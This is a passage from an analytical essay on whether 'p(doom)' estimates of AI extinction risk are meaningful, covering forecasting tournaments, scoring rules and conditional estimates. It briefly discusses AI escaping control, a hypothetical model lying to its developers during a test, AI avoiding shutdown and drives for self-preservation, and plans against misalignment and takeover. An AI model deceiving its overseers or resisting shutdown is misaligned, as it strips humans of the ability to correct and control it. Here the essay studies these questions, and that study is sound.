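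Individual scores vary by chance far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1 for both rules, so the typical error in an average over N questions is √(0.1/N). For this error to be smaller than the difference between F and G, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or a hundred million and a trillion questions when ε is 0.01. Including the constants left out of these estimates raises the requirements to about 2 billion and 2 trillion questions for each forecaster.

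The mathematics is sound, but the enormous numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. Nearly all the noise then comes from ordinary events, because F may have had worse luck with close elections than G had with theirs. Forecasting contests usually avoid this problem. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for example, explains that the site ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd.

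If F and G answer the same questions, they give the same forecast whenever p is at least 1%, so only the tail questions, where p is below 1%, can separate their scores. With the Brier score, the difference between them on a tail question has a mean of ε²/3 and a variance of about ε³/3. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once its expected lead is about 1.645 standard deviations, which takes roughly 8/ε tail questions, or 800. With the logarithmic score, the mean and the variance are both about ε/4, and F needs roughly 11/ε tail questions, or 1,100. Since a fraction ε of all questions are in the tail, the total is about 8/ε² or 11/ε². That is roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, instead of a hundred million or a trillion.

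An organiser who cared about unlikely events could ask only about a thousand of them and leave out the other 99,000 questions. That would still be a big project compared with the Good Judgment Project data on rounding, which covered 380 questions of all kinds. Small differences in skill can also be hard to detect, even when forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by 0.26 points per question, but results varied so much between questions that chance could easily explain the gap.

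G's fault in the thought experiment is also much milder than the one Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, which is saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities in G's tail are spread evenly and average 0.5%, so G is typically wrong by a factor of about two. Only one tail question in 10,000 has a true probability below one in a million.

Someone who regularly said 1% about one-in-a-million events would be fairly easy to catch, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to say that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". If the 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events occurred would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If one in a million were right, it would be 99.97%. So if none occurred, the evidence would favour the lower figure by about 20 to 1.

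For extinction, it is hard to find the 300 events. They would have to be independent, and the forecaster would have to judge them by the same kind of reasoning that produced the p(doom). We could ask for the chance that each new AI model escapes its developer's control within a year, but the models resemble each other and come from a few companies, so 300 of them might amount to only a few independent tests. A forecaster could also be right about all of them and wrong about whether an escape would lead to extinction.

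Narayanan and Kapoor also make the broader claim that a good record on other questions doesn't carry over to extinction. This goes a little too far, since a person who has correctly forecast how capable AI would become has shown some understanding of one step in the argument for doom. But hardly any forecasts have been resolved about the other steps, such as whether people could control a system smarter than they are.

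Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% risks an infinite penalty. Suppose Maya thinks the probability of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. A proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean, about 3.4%, but they suggest that the median, 0.1%, may be closer to her true belief. Yet the mean is the overall chance of the disaster given what she believes, so reporting it isn't exaggeration. It is also the figure she should use when deciding how much to pay for insurance.

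### The tournament's first results

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the forecasts from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Outcomes were by then known for 38 of the 172 questions, none of which, naturally, was about extinction. The institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

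| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them, so together they may be little stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI progress than one result alone. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

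Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own technology, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. The groups' similar accuracy weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that anyone who puts some trust in the tournament's risk estimates should trust the superforecasters' more. They based it on earlier research which found that domain experts forecast less well.

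Neither group's accuracy was impressive. Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

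The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This result gives no reason to believe the worried participants over the unworried ones, or the reverse. It is also only weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant to the question, because the accuracy score combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A test using only the AI questions would be more relevant but would rely on few outcomes. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, which the superforecasters thought 1% likely and the experts 9%.

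### More recent surprises

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. But the hard section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the improvement was smaller than the scores suggest.

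The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons also soon looked too low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the longest that a model can complete 80% of the time. When a survey began in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters had been further behind than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but in this survey they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

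Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes too low, sometimes too high and sometimes accurate. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged most of the median forecasts good and found only one large miss, of 20 percentage points, on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A later correction to the result for simple computer tasks doubled the miss on that forecast to about 13 points. Both forecasts were too low. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI development in early 2025.

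Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* considers two explanations for the run of low forecasts. The first is that AI abilities tend to rise together, so what looks like a dozen errors may be a single error, and even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes wrong. The second is that forecasters normally do best by starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, but with AI it may work better to reason from a big idea, in this case scaling laws, the observed regularities in how AI models improve with more data and computing power.

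If the second explanation is right, it weakens the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk to the extent that they rely on base rates, but it does much less to support the high estimates. Someone surprised by AI progress should probably expect powerful AI sooner, but a mathematics score doesn't show whether people would lose control of such AI. And reasoning from big ideas has done badly on most other subjects, which is why forecasters learned to avoid it.

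### Skill over decades

Forecasters with good records have mostly earned them on questions that closed within about a year. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that the benefits of better forecasting may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, though they think even this could save a great many lives. That is a good reason to forecast the early signs of a disaster, but it lends little support to anyone's estimate of extinction risk by 2100.

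Records of long-range forecasting accuracy are scarce because researchers have to wait decades for the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one encouraging study, of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and suggests avoiding the wait by asking an AI system with no knowledge of recent history to forecast it. Companies that build forecasting systems already do this over shorter periods, using snapshots of old data. If the systems did well over decades, we would learn that long-range skill is possible and which methods produce it, but not whether it extends to human extinction, which has no historical examples.

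AI systems forecast well enough to make the experiment interesting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they have probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test of short-range questions. Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024.

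### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

The organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which does not rely on outcomes, for its long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two teams that cannot communicate. Forecasters win larger prizes the closer their forecasts are to the other team's median.

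The method works only if people who are trying to match each other's answers end up aiming for the truth, but they could also agree on a different answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer if the others keep theirs. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and everyone believes that anyone who does it will arrive at the same figure, then zero and 100 million can't win the prize and 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

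In the first of two studies, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten short-range questions on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for the best Brier scores and another group prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that its prizes would be decided by a random draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third, which had no incentive to be accurate. On a second measure, which used the full range of outcomes each person thought likely, the group with Brier prizes did slightly better than the group matching the panel.

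In the second study, in August 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 11 policies, such as a mask mandate, and under two packages of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring in settings like this one, but that comparison comes from the first study. The second study could not make it, because nobody can observe how many people a mask mandate would have saved if the government had imposed it.

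Only the teams' forecasts of what would happen without new policies could be checked against actual outcomes, and these were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, but there were just under 317,000 in the first nine months. So skilled forecasters can agree closely under reciprocal scoring and still be wrong by a factor of almost three. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported a forecast that differed from their exact belief, though the differences averaged only 15%.

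Extinction from AI is a much harder case for the method. The argument about Anna, Bob and Charlie works only if people expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer, and the tournament's participants worked for five months without converging. The method can also penalise knowledge that others lack. A forecaster who has seen a worrying unpublished result at an AI company can expect to score better by leaving it out of her answer if she thinks the other team has not heard of it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But a company's secrets are hidden from all 50 for the same reason, so the chances are not independent.

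The model Karger and colleagues use shows how strongly published medians could attract later forecasts. In it, a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, and reports a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects others to say. Suppose she believes the risk is 10%, expects everyone else to stay near a published figure of 1%, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth. She will report (10% + 4 × 1%) ÷ 5, or 2.8%. If the others reason the same way, the next median will be close to the last one whatever they privately believe, and a larger prize will bring it closer.

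Questions about what other people will say are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error in its interpretation of such a question. A panellist who is certain that AI progress will be rapid might still predict that only 20% of her colleagues will eventually say it was, so her answer should not be read as a 20% probability of rapid progress.

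## What a single number leaves out

Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) think that catastrophe is very likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he spent two decades yelling at people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines", meaning guesses about when AGI will arrive, at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, they started trading p(doom)s instead, which he thinks fill the same psychological role. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he makes five objections:

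- The probability ought to be conditional on what people do.
- People with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
- Forcing rough intuitions into numbers may distort them.
- Most people have never had the basic training in calibration that they would need to express such a number meaningfully.
- The number works as a badge of identity, like "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think about the underlying facts without social pressure.

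None of these problems would go away if everyone agreed on what "doom" meant.

### Two people at 20%

Suppose Ines and Tom both think there is a 20% chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI this century. Ines thinks it would happen slowly. Companies and governments would hand one decision after another to AI systems, because those that refused would fall behind, until people had no practical way to take them back. Tom thinks a single system would take over suddenly, having become far more capable than its developers realised.

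A foundation asks Tom and Ines about a campaign to merge the leading AI companies into one heavily guarded government project. Tom thinks the merger would cut the risk to 10%, because fewer people would be building dangerous systems and they would have more time for testing. Ines thinks it would raise the risk to 30%, because a government with such a project would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Tom would fund the campaign and Ines would fund its opponents. If the foundation averages their answers, it will conclude that the merger would leave the risk unchanged at 20%, which neither of them believes.

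Real disagreements can be just as stark. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk very seriously but worries less than many others about AI escaping control. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to make terrible weapons. On this view, much alignment research makes things worse. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) compares it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, and few customers would want a chatbot that behaved unpredictably, so the research helps attract the money that pays for more powerful systems. Others can then remove the safeguards. He says he is torn, because safe systems may be impossible without such research. Someone who fears a system like Tom's could give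 the same p(doom) as Nielsen and have no such doubts about funding alignment research.

A LessWrong reader compares p(doom) to an average. Two people at a party each have a list of numbers, and each says their list averages seven. They may assume their lists are similar, but one could be 6, 7, 8 and the other 1, 1, 19. Before they shared their averages, they were at least aware that they knew nothing about each other's lists.

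Any summary leaves something out, and nobody rejects averages for that reason. The objection is a good argument against treating equal numbers as agreement, or a group's average as a guide to what the group would support. It is a less convincing reason to keep the number secret, since Ines and Tom would find out how they differ as soon as one asked the other for reasons.

### Forecasting what people can still change

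Critics who say that p(doom) ignores human choice may be making any of three claims. One is that people cannot have a credence about something they control. But a forecast can take your own choice into account. If a friend asks how likely you are to say "Zimbabwe" in the next minute, it seems odd to answer with a forecast when you could just decide, but you can still predict that you almost certainly won't, because you have no reason to.

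Hardly anyone controls whether AI causes a catastrophe. One LessWrong reader guesses that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst choices. He can forecast the outcome much as a voter can forecast an election. Others object that groups of like-minded people decide together, so each should consider what the whole group could achieve. This is a good reason to vote or campaign, but a member can still predict what the group will do. Even a tiny effect can be well worth having when billions of lives are at stake.

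The claim has more force for the few people who might substantially change the outcome. Suppose two governments would each slow down AI development only if they expected the other to do so. A forecast that both will slow down would come true if both believed it, and so would a forecast that neither will. The leaders can assign a probability to the outcome, but the evidence may not settle which probability to assign, because their own expectations affect what happens. A leader who publicly predicts that a rival will keep racing may also make this more likely, much as a man who tells his wife there is a 10% chance they will divorce may make divorce more likely.

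Another claim is that unconditional numbers encourage fatalism. Nielsen became frustrated with "probability of doom" after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it as though their choices could not change the outcome. Low numbers can have a similar effect. Some people give a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down, but a listener who hears only the number may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary.

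A high p(doom) does not logically imply fatalism. The captain of a school football team playing against top professionals can expect to lose and still try everything to win. One forecaster says that when her p(doom) rose from 70% to 80%, she thought harder about whether she was doing the most helpful things she could, and that a later fall to 60% made her more confident that her work could succeed. Her story and Nielsen's are anecdotes, so it is unclear how often a high number discourages people, though it probably sometimes does.

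### Risk given a policy

The strongest claim is the third, that the useful quantity is the risk given a particular course of action. One LessWrong reader puts the chance that any human will be alive in a hundred years at 7%, or 98% if all AI research somehow stopped now. The second figure shows that he blames AI for nearly all of the danger and thinks people could avoid it.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a more detailed example. His plans differ in how much political will they need and how much time they leave for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of slow, controlled AI development, and he puts the risk of AI takeover at 7%. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%. Suppose these were the only two possibilities. Of two people who accepted both figures, one who thought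 Plan A 90% likely would put the overall risk at about 14%, and one who thought it 10% likely would put it at about 68%. Those two totals alone would not reveal that the two people agree about the technology and disagree only about politics.

Conditional estimates can mislead too. People who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't, even though ambulances save lives. Similarly, governments might agree to Plan A only after a frightening accident had shown that AI was very hard to control, and the high risk in that situation would make the plan look less helpful than it was. Or only unusually competent governments might agree to it, which would make the plan look too helpful, because they would have handled AI better than most under any plan. People giving a conditional estimate therefore need to say whether they are estimating the risk if we made the plan happen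 or if we learned that it had happened.

People must also be able to recognise when the condition is met. Another reader puts the probability of disaster at 95% or more if whatever people try turns out to be insufficient. But calling an effort insufficient is close to saying that it fails, so the estimate reveals little about which efforts would succeed. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests asking about the risk if people build superintelligence soon, "under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter replies that people will use whatever techniques exist when they build it, so the answer could greatly exaggerate the real danger, and others would then quote it as a forecast.

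People choosing what to work on need to estimate how likely they are to bring a plan about, as well as how much it would reduce the risk. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, in which a leading company uses a lead of a few months for safety work, or a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. If Greenblatt's figures measure the effects of the plans, a campaign with a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing Plan E with Plan A would reduce the risk by an average of 0.068 percentage points. A project with a 10% chance of reducing the risk by five points would reduce it by an average of 0.5 points, about seven times as much.

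### Counting the same evidence twice

When people exchange numbers without their reasons, they may also count the same evidence several times. Suppose Mia and Leo each think some disaster is 1% likely, or odds of 1 to 99. They discuss a scientific report and agree that its findings are ten times more probable if the disaster is coming than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten and gets 10 to 99, or about 9%.

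Later they compare numbers. Mia notices that Leo has gone from 1% to 9%, assumes that he has found evidence worth a factor of ten, and multiplies her odds by ten again. Leo does the same. Their odds are now 100 to 99, so both think the disaster is about 50% likely. If they repeat the mistake, they will reach 91%, though they have only one report. If they had read two independent reports, 50% would have been correct, but Mia can't tell from Leo's 9% which situation she is in.

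Few people update so mechanically, but people who average estimates can make a milder version of the mistake. Suppose a man guesses that an ox weighs 400 kilograms, and a woman who would have guessed 800 hears him and says 600. Their stated guesses average 500, while their independent guesses would have averaged 600, so his guess counts for three quarters of the result and hers for one quarter. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% already allows for other people's views, so averaging it with his colleagues' figures counts their views twice.

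Reporting inside views separately reduces this problem. The woman could say that she would guess 800 on her own and 600 after hearing the man, and whoever combines the guesses could use the 800. She would still act on the 600, her best estimate. Listeners can also ask how much someone has changed their mind. A born pessimist might start at 99% for extinction, or odds of 99 to 1, and then drop to 90%, or 9 to 1, after learning of a promising alignment technique. His 90% still sounds alarming, even though the news was encouraging enough to cut his odds of extinction by a factor of 11.

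An inside view is not always a good estimate, though. One writer on LessWrong reports that he fails whenever he tries to imagine in detail how the development of superintelligence could go well. In that sense his p(doom) is 100%, and he wants people who calculate averages to use this figure, although he is much less certain once he allows for his own ignorance. They probably shouldn't use it, because failing to imagine a good outcome is some evidence of danger but doesn't justify a probability of 100%. Nielsen remembers widespread dread of overpopulation and of the hole in the ozone layer, and warns that it is easy to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". Under the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 100% would also make the group's answer 100%, unless someone else had answered 0%.

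### Forcing intuitions into numbers

Yudkowsky calls people's beliefs about doom "pretty rough log-odds". On a log-odds scale, every tenfold change in the odds is a step of the same size. Someone whose intuition is even odds, but accurate only to within one step, could therefore honestly give any figure from 9% to 91%. He suspects that making a mind express its intuitions this way may harm it, and says he doesn't force his own to do so.

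One reader has often seen the same person claim that giving numbers harms people's judgement, but has never found a longer defence of the claim. The reader thinks the gains in clarity and consistency outweigh any harm. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project had to give percentages for hundreds of questions, and their experience makes it hard to believe that numbers generally ruin people's judgement. Forecasts of extinction may be different, because no outcomes will correct a number that someone has grown attached to.

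The claim that numbers distort conversations has better support. One LessWrong writer leaves them out of his posts because, in his experience, about half the comments would then be about the number instead of the argument. A defender of numbers answers that people should learn how a probability can mislead and publish descriptions of possible futures alongside it.

An hour of calibration training measurably improved the Good Judgment volunteers' forecasts. Yudkowsky objects to demanding numbers from people who cannot express them meaningfully, and the college graduates whose estimates collapsed when the question changed are an example. But training people on questions that have answers does not show that they will be calibrated on extinction, and even very well-trained superforecasters disagree about it by many orders of magnitude. So his objection is a reason to reject most untrained people's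 numbers, but it does not show that anyone else's are reliable. A commenter proposes asking people whether they expect everyone to be dead because of AI within the next few decades. They can answer "probably not" or "it depends", and add a percentage if they have one.

Neel Nanda, a researcher known for his work on the inner workings of AI models, hates being asked for his p(doom). He told an interviewer that he would not answer because he had little confidence in his figure, and because routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. The first reason is weaker, because he could have given a wide range or said that he was guessing. The second depends on how the audience will use the answer. An interviewer who wants a headline will probably drop any qualification, so refusing may be the only way to avoid being quoted without it. But if cautious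 people refuse and confident people answer, the published lists will make experts look more certain than they are.

### The number as a badge

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King calls the term a shibboleth, a word that identifies members of a group. People who worry about AI celebrate when somebody powerful uses it. The discussion of Yudkowsky's thread adds that people with a high p(doom) often dismiss people with a low one, and vice versa. If members with unusual numbers leave or keep quiet, each group hears fewer objections and becomes more extreme. Even *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that stating numbers makes a group's accepted beliefs easier to see and may discourage people from holding or sharing different ones.

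Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who thinks many estimates of AI risk are too high, describes such pressure in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023). He writes that people around him expected him to simply accept a well-known argument that one method, which tended to produce lower estimates, was biased, but he wanted to give the argument some weight without treating it as settled. One reply suggested that these people might be confusing four different claims, including that they found the argument convincing and that it had refuted the other side, a confusion that can arise even when nobody mentions a p(doom).

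A critic of King's post made the related point that believing AI may kill everyone identifies a person's group far more clearly than using the term does. King answered that people often react to phrases more than to ideas. Some who give to effective charities, for example, reject the label "effective altruist". Changing the vocabulary might therefore help with outsiders, but probably not much with insiders. By Yudkowsky's account, the people he finally talked out of exchanging timelines started exchanging p(doom)s instead.

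Nielsen thinks people often go along with their friends on existential risk from AI because the arguments for and against it are too weak to compel agreement. By contrast, physicists once found it hard to believe that time passes more slowly for fast-moving objects, but the evidence soon forced them to agree. He considers going along with friends a sensible response to a very difficult problem. If he is right, a person's probability of doom is more a result of group loyalty than a cause of it.

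Nielsen also thinks that p(doom) is mainly useful for marketing. When a respected person gives a high or low number, others may stop and ask why, but he dislikes concepts that are good for marketing and bad for understanding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the term as catchy enough to get people thinking about existential risk, which they would otherwise ignore. A catchy term can attract attention and also hinder understanding, so whether it is worth using depends on whether the people it attracts go on to consider the arguments.

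### Asking for a policy

Yudkowsky would prefer people to ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One reader answered that if AGI requires far larger models than today's, he thinks the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, backed by a military treaty between the United States and China. If someone could build AGI for less than $50 million with a few simple insights, he fears that no policy would be enough. His answer shows, as a percentage would not, that he considers superintelligence uncontrollable and that his hope depends on how expensive AGI is.

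Talking about policy can also uncover agreement. Another reader had been arguing with someone about the value of free speech without making progress. When the reader described the rules he wanted for social media, they quickly agreed on what to do.

Readers nevertheless found many faults in the question. It doesn't specify whether the policy belongs to the United Nations, the American government or the people who run AI companies. If either of two policies would work, neither is necessary. The answer depends on a person's model of AI as much as a p(doom) does, and is harder to come up with. An answer of "nothing" could mean either that we are safe without a policy or that no policy can save us.

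The most important complaint concerns the word "prevent". Every policy leaves some risk, so it is unclear whether Yudkowsky wants one that reduces the chance of extinction to 50%, 10% or 1%. A defender of the question called this complaint needlessly intellectual, because when someone asks how to fix a door, you tell them to replace the hinge without discussing the probability that it will work. The reply was that fixing a door is much easier than predicting the future. In 1920, nobody could have named the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years, though people could usefully have discussed what would make peace more likely.

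Naming who would act and how much risk may remain can fix most of these faults. An example is "What could the American and Chinese governments do to bring the chance of AI takeover by 2050 below 5%?" This keeps the strengths of Yudkowsky's question, its focus on action and on how things work. But it is also a question about a conditional probability, because answering it requires some idea of how likely takeover would be under different policies.

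One participant in the discussion, who works on preventing AI takeover, thinks it would be "crazy to never give bottom-line estimates" of how likely a takeover is. But most of the probabilities he considers valuable are conditional, such as the risk if AI systems turn out to be scheming against their developers, or if a responsible company has a three-year lead, so his position is closer to Yudkowsky's than it sounds. Conditional estimates don't show how worried someone is unless we also know how likely that person thinks the conditions are. Someone who puts the risk at 7% with a treaty and 75% without one may expect the treaty next year or never, and people deciding whether to work on AI or on preventing the next pandemic would need to know which.

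## Working through the reasoning: what it reveals and how it fails

Two people can exchange probabilities, even conditional ones, and still not know why they differ. To find out, they can work together to write the argument for catastrophe as a list of premises that would establish the conclusion if all of them were true. Each person says which premise they reject and what they would have to observe before accepting it. If someone cannot name such an observation, they list the premises that would establish the rejected one and repeat the process. They stop when they reach something they can check or a difference they cannot break down any further.

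A short argument for catastrophe might run as follows:

1. This century, people will build AI systems that far surpass humans at planning, persuasion and research.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Nobody will correct those goals before the systems are able to resist correction.
4. Systems that have unintended goals and can resist correction will kill everyone or take control permanently.
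5. So AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century.

Helen and Omar, two imaginary experts, both think the conclusion is false. Helen rejects premise 2, because she expects systems that learn from human writing to pick up ordinary human aims. Omar accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 3. He expects bad goals to become visible while systems are still weak, and companies to fix them because customers won't pay for a product that works against their interests. Suppose researchers catch a new model lying to its developers during a test. Helen should worry more, since she did not expect this. Omar may worry less, since the researchers caught it. He would worry more if the company knew about the lying for a year and kept selling the model.

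In a second round, Helen might trace her view to the claim that a system trained to imitate kind people becomes kind, rather than just good at imitating them. Researchers can study that claim, for example by comparing how a model behaves in obvious tests and in disguised ones.

Writing the argument down also exposes an ambiguity in "unintended goals". Premise 2 is easy to accept if the phrase includes a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, but premise 4 is absurd if it is about flattery. Premise 4 is plausible only for goals that people would obstruct by staying alive or in charge. Someone who reads premise 2 in the mild sense and premise 4 in the strong one can therefore agree with every premise without having any reason to believe the conclusion.

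Real experts also object to different steps. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews, then used them to write the statements for the survey of AI experts. In the survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. But 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

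The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents' factual beliefs were also correlated with their wishes. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon rated the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated the claim 1.8. Perhaps they first judged whether AI could be turned off and then decided how soon they wanted AGI. But some may have started from how they felt about AGI and accepted the premises that suited that feeling. If so, better evidence about off switches would do little to change their overall view.

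### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to examine the reasoning on both sides is an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute organised it in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the views of forecasters and specialists closer together. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 collaboration.

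The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median sceptic put its probability by 2100 at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

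Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites this 250-fold difference as a sign of how little agreement there is, and suggests that imprecise terms may explain some of the disagreement about AI risk. But the organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the difference does not measure disagreement among experts in general. Vagueness about "doom" also cannot explain much of the difference, since everyone answered a question with the same detailed definition.

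The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Participants then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a call with someone from the other camp, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and find the cruxes of their disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so participants probably studied the sceptics' case less than the case for concern.

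By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen to 20%. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the other three mentioned learning something relevant, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

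Alexander had suggested after the 2022 tournament that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. That explanation doesn't work well here, because the two camps still disagreed after 80 hours. In a final survey, members of each camp also listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the opposing case largely matched their opponents' own. Still, a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

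### What the cruxes explained

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that could be settled by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on a few of the most promising. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would then think about catastrophe by 2100.

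The crux that did most to bring the camps together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
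| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

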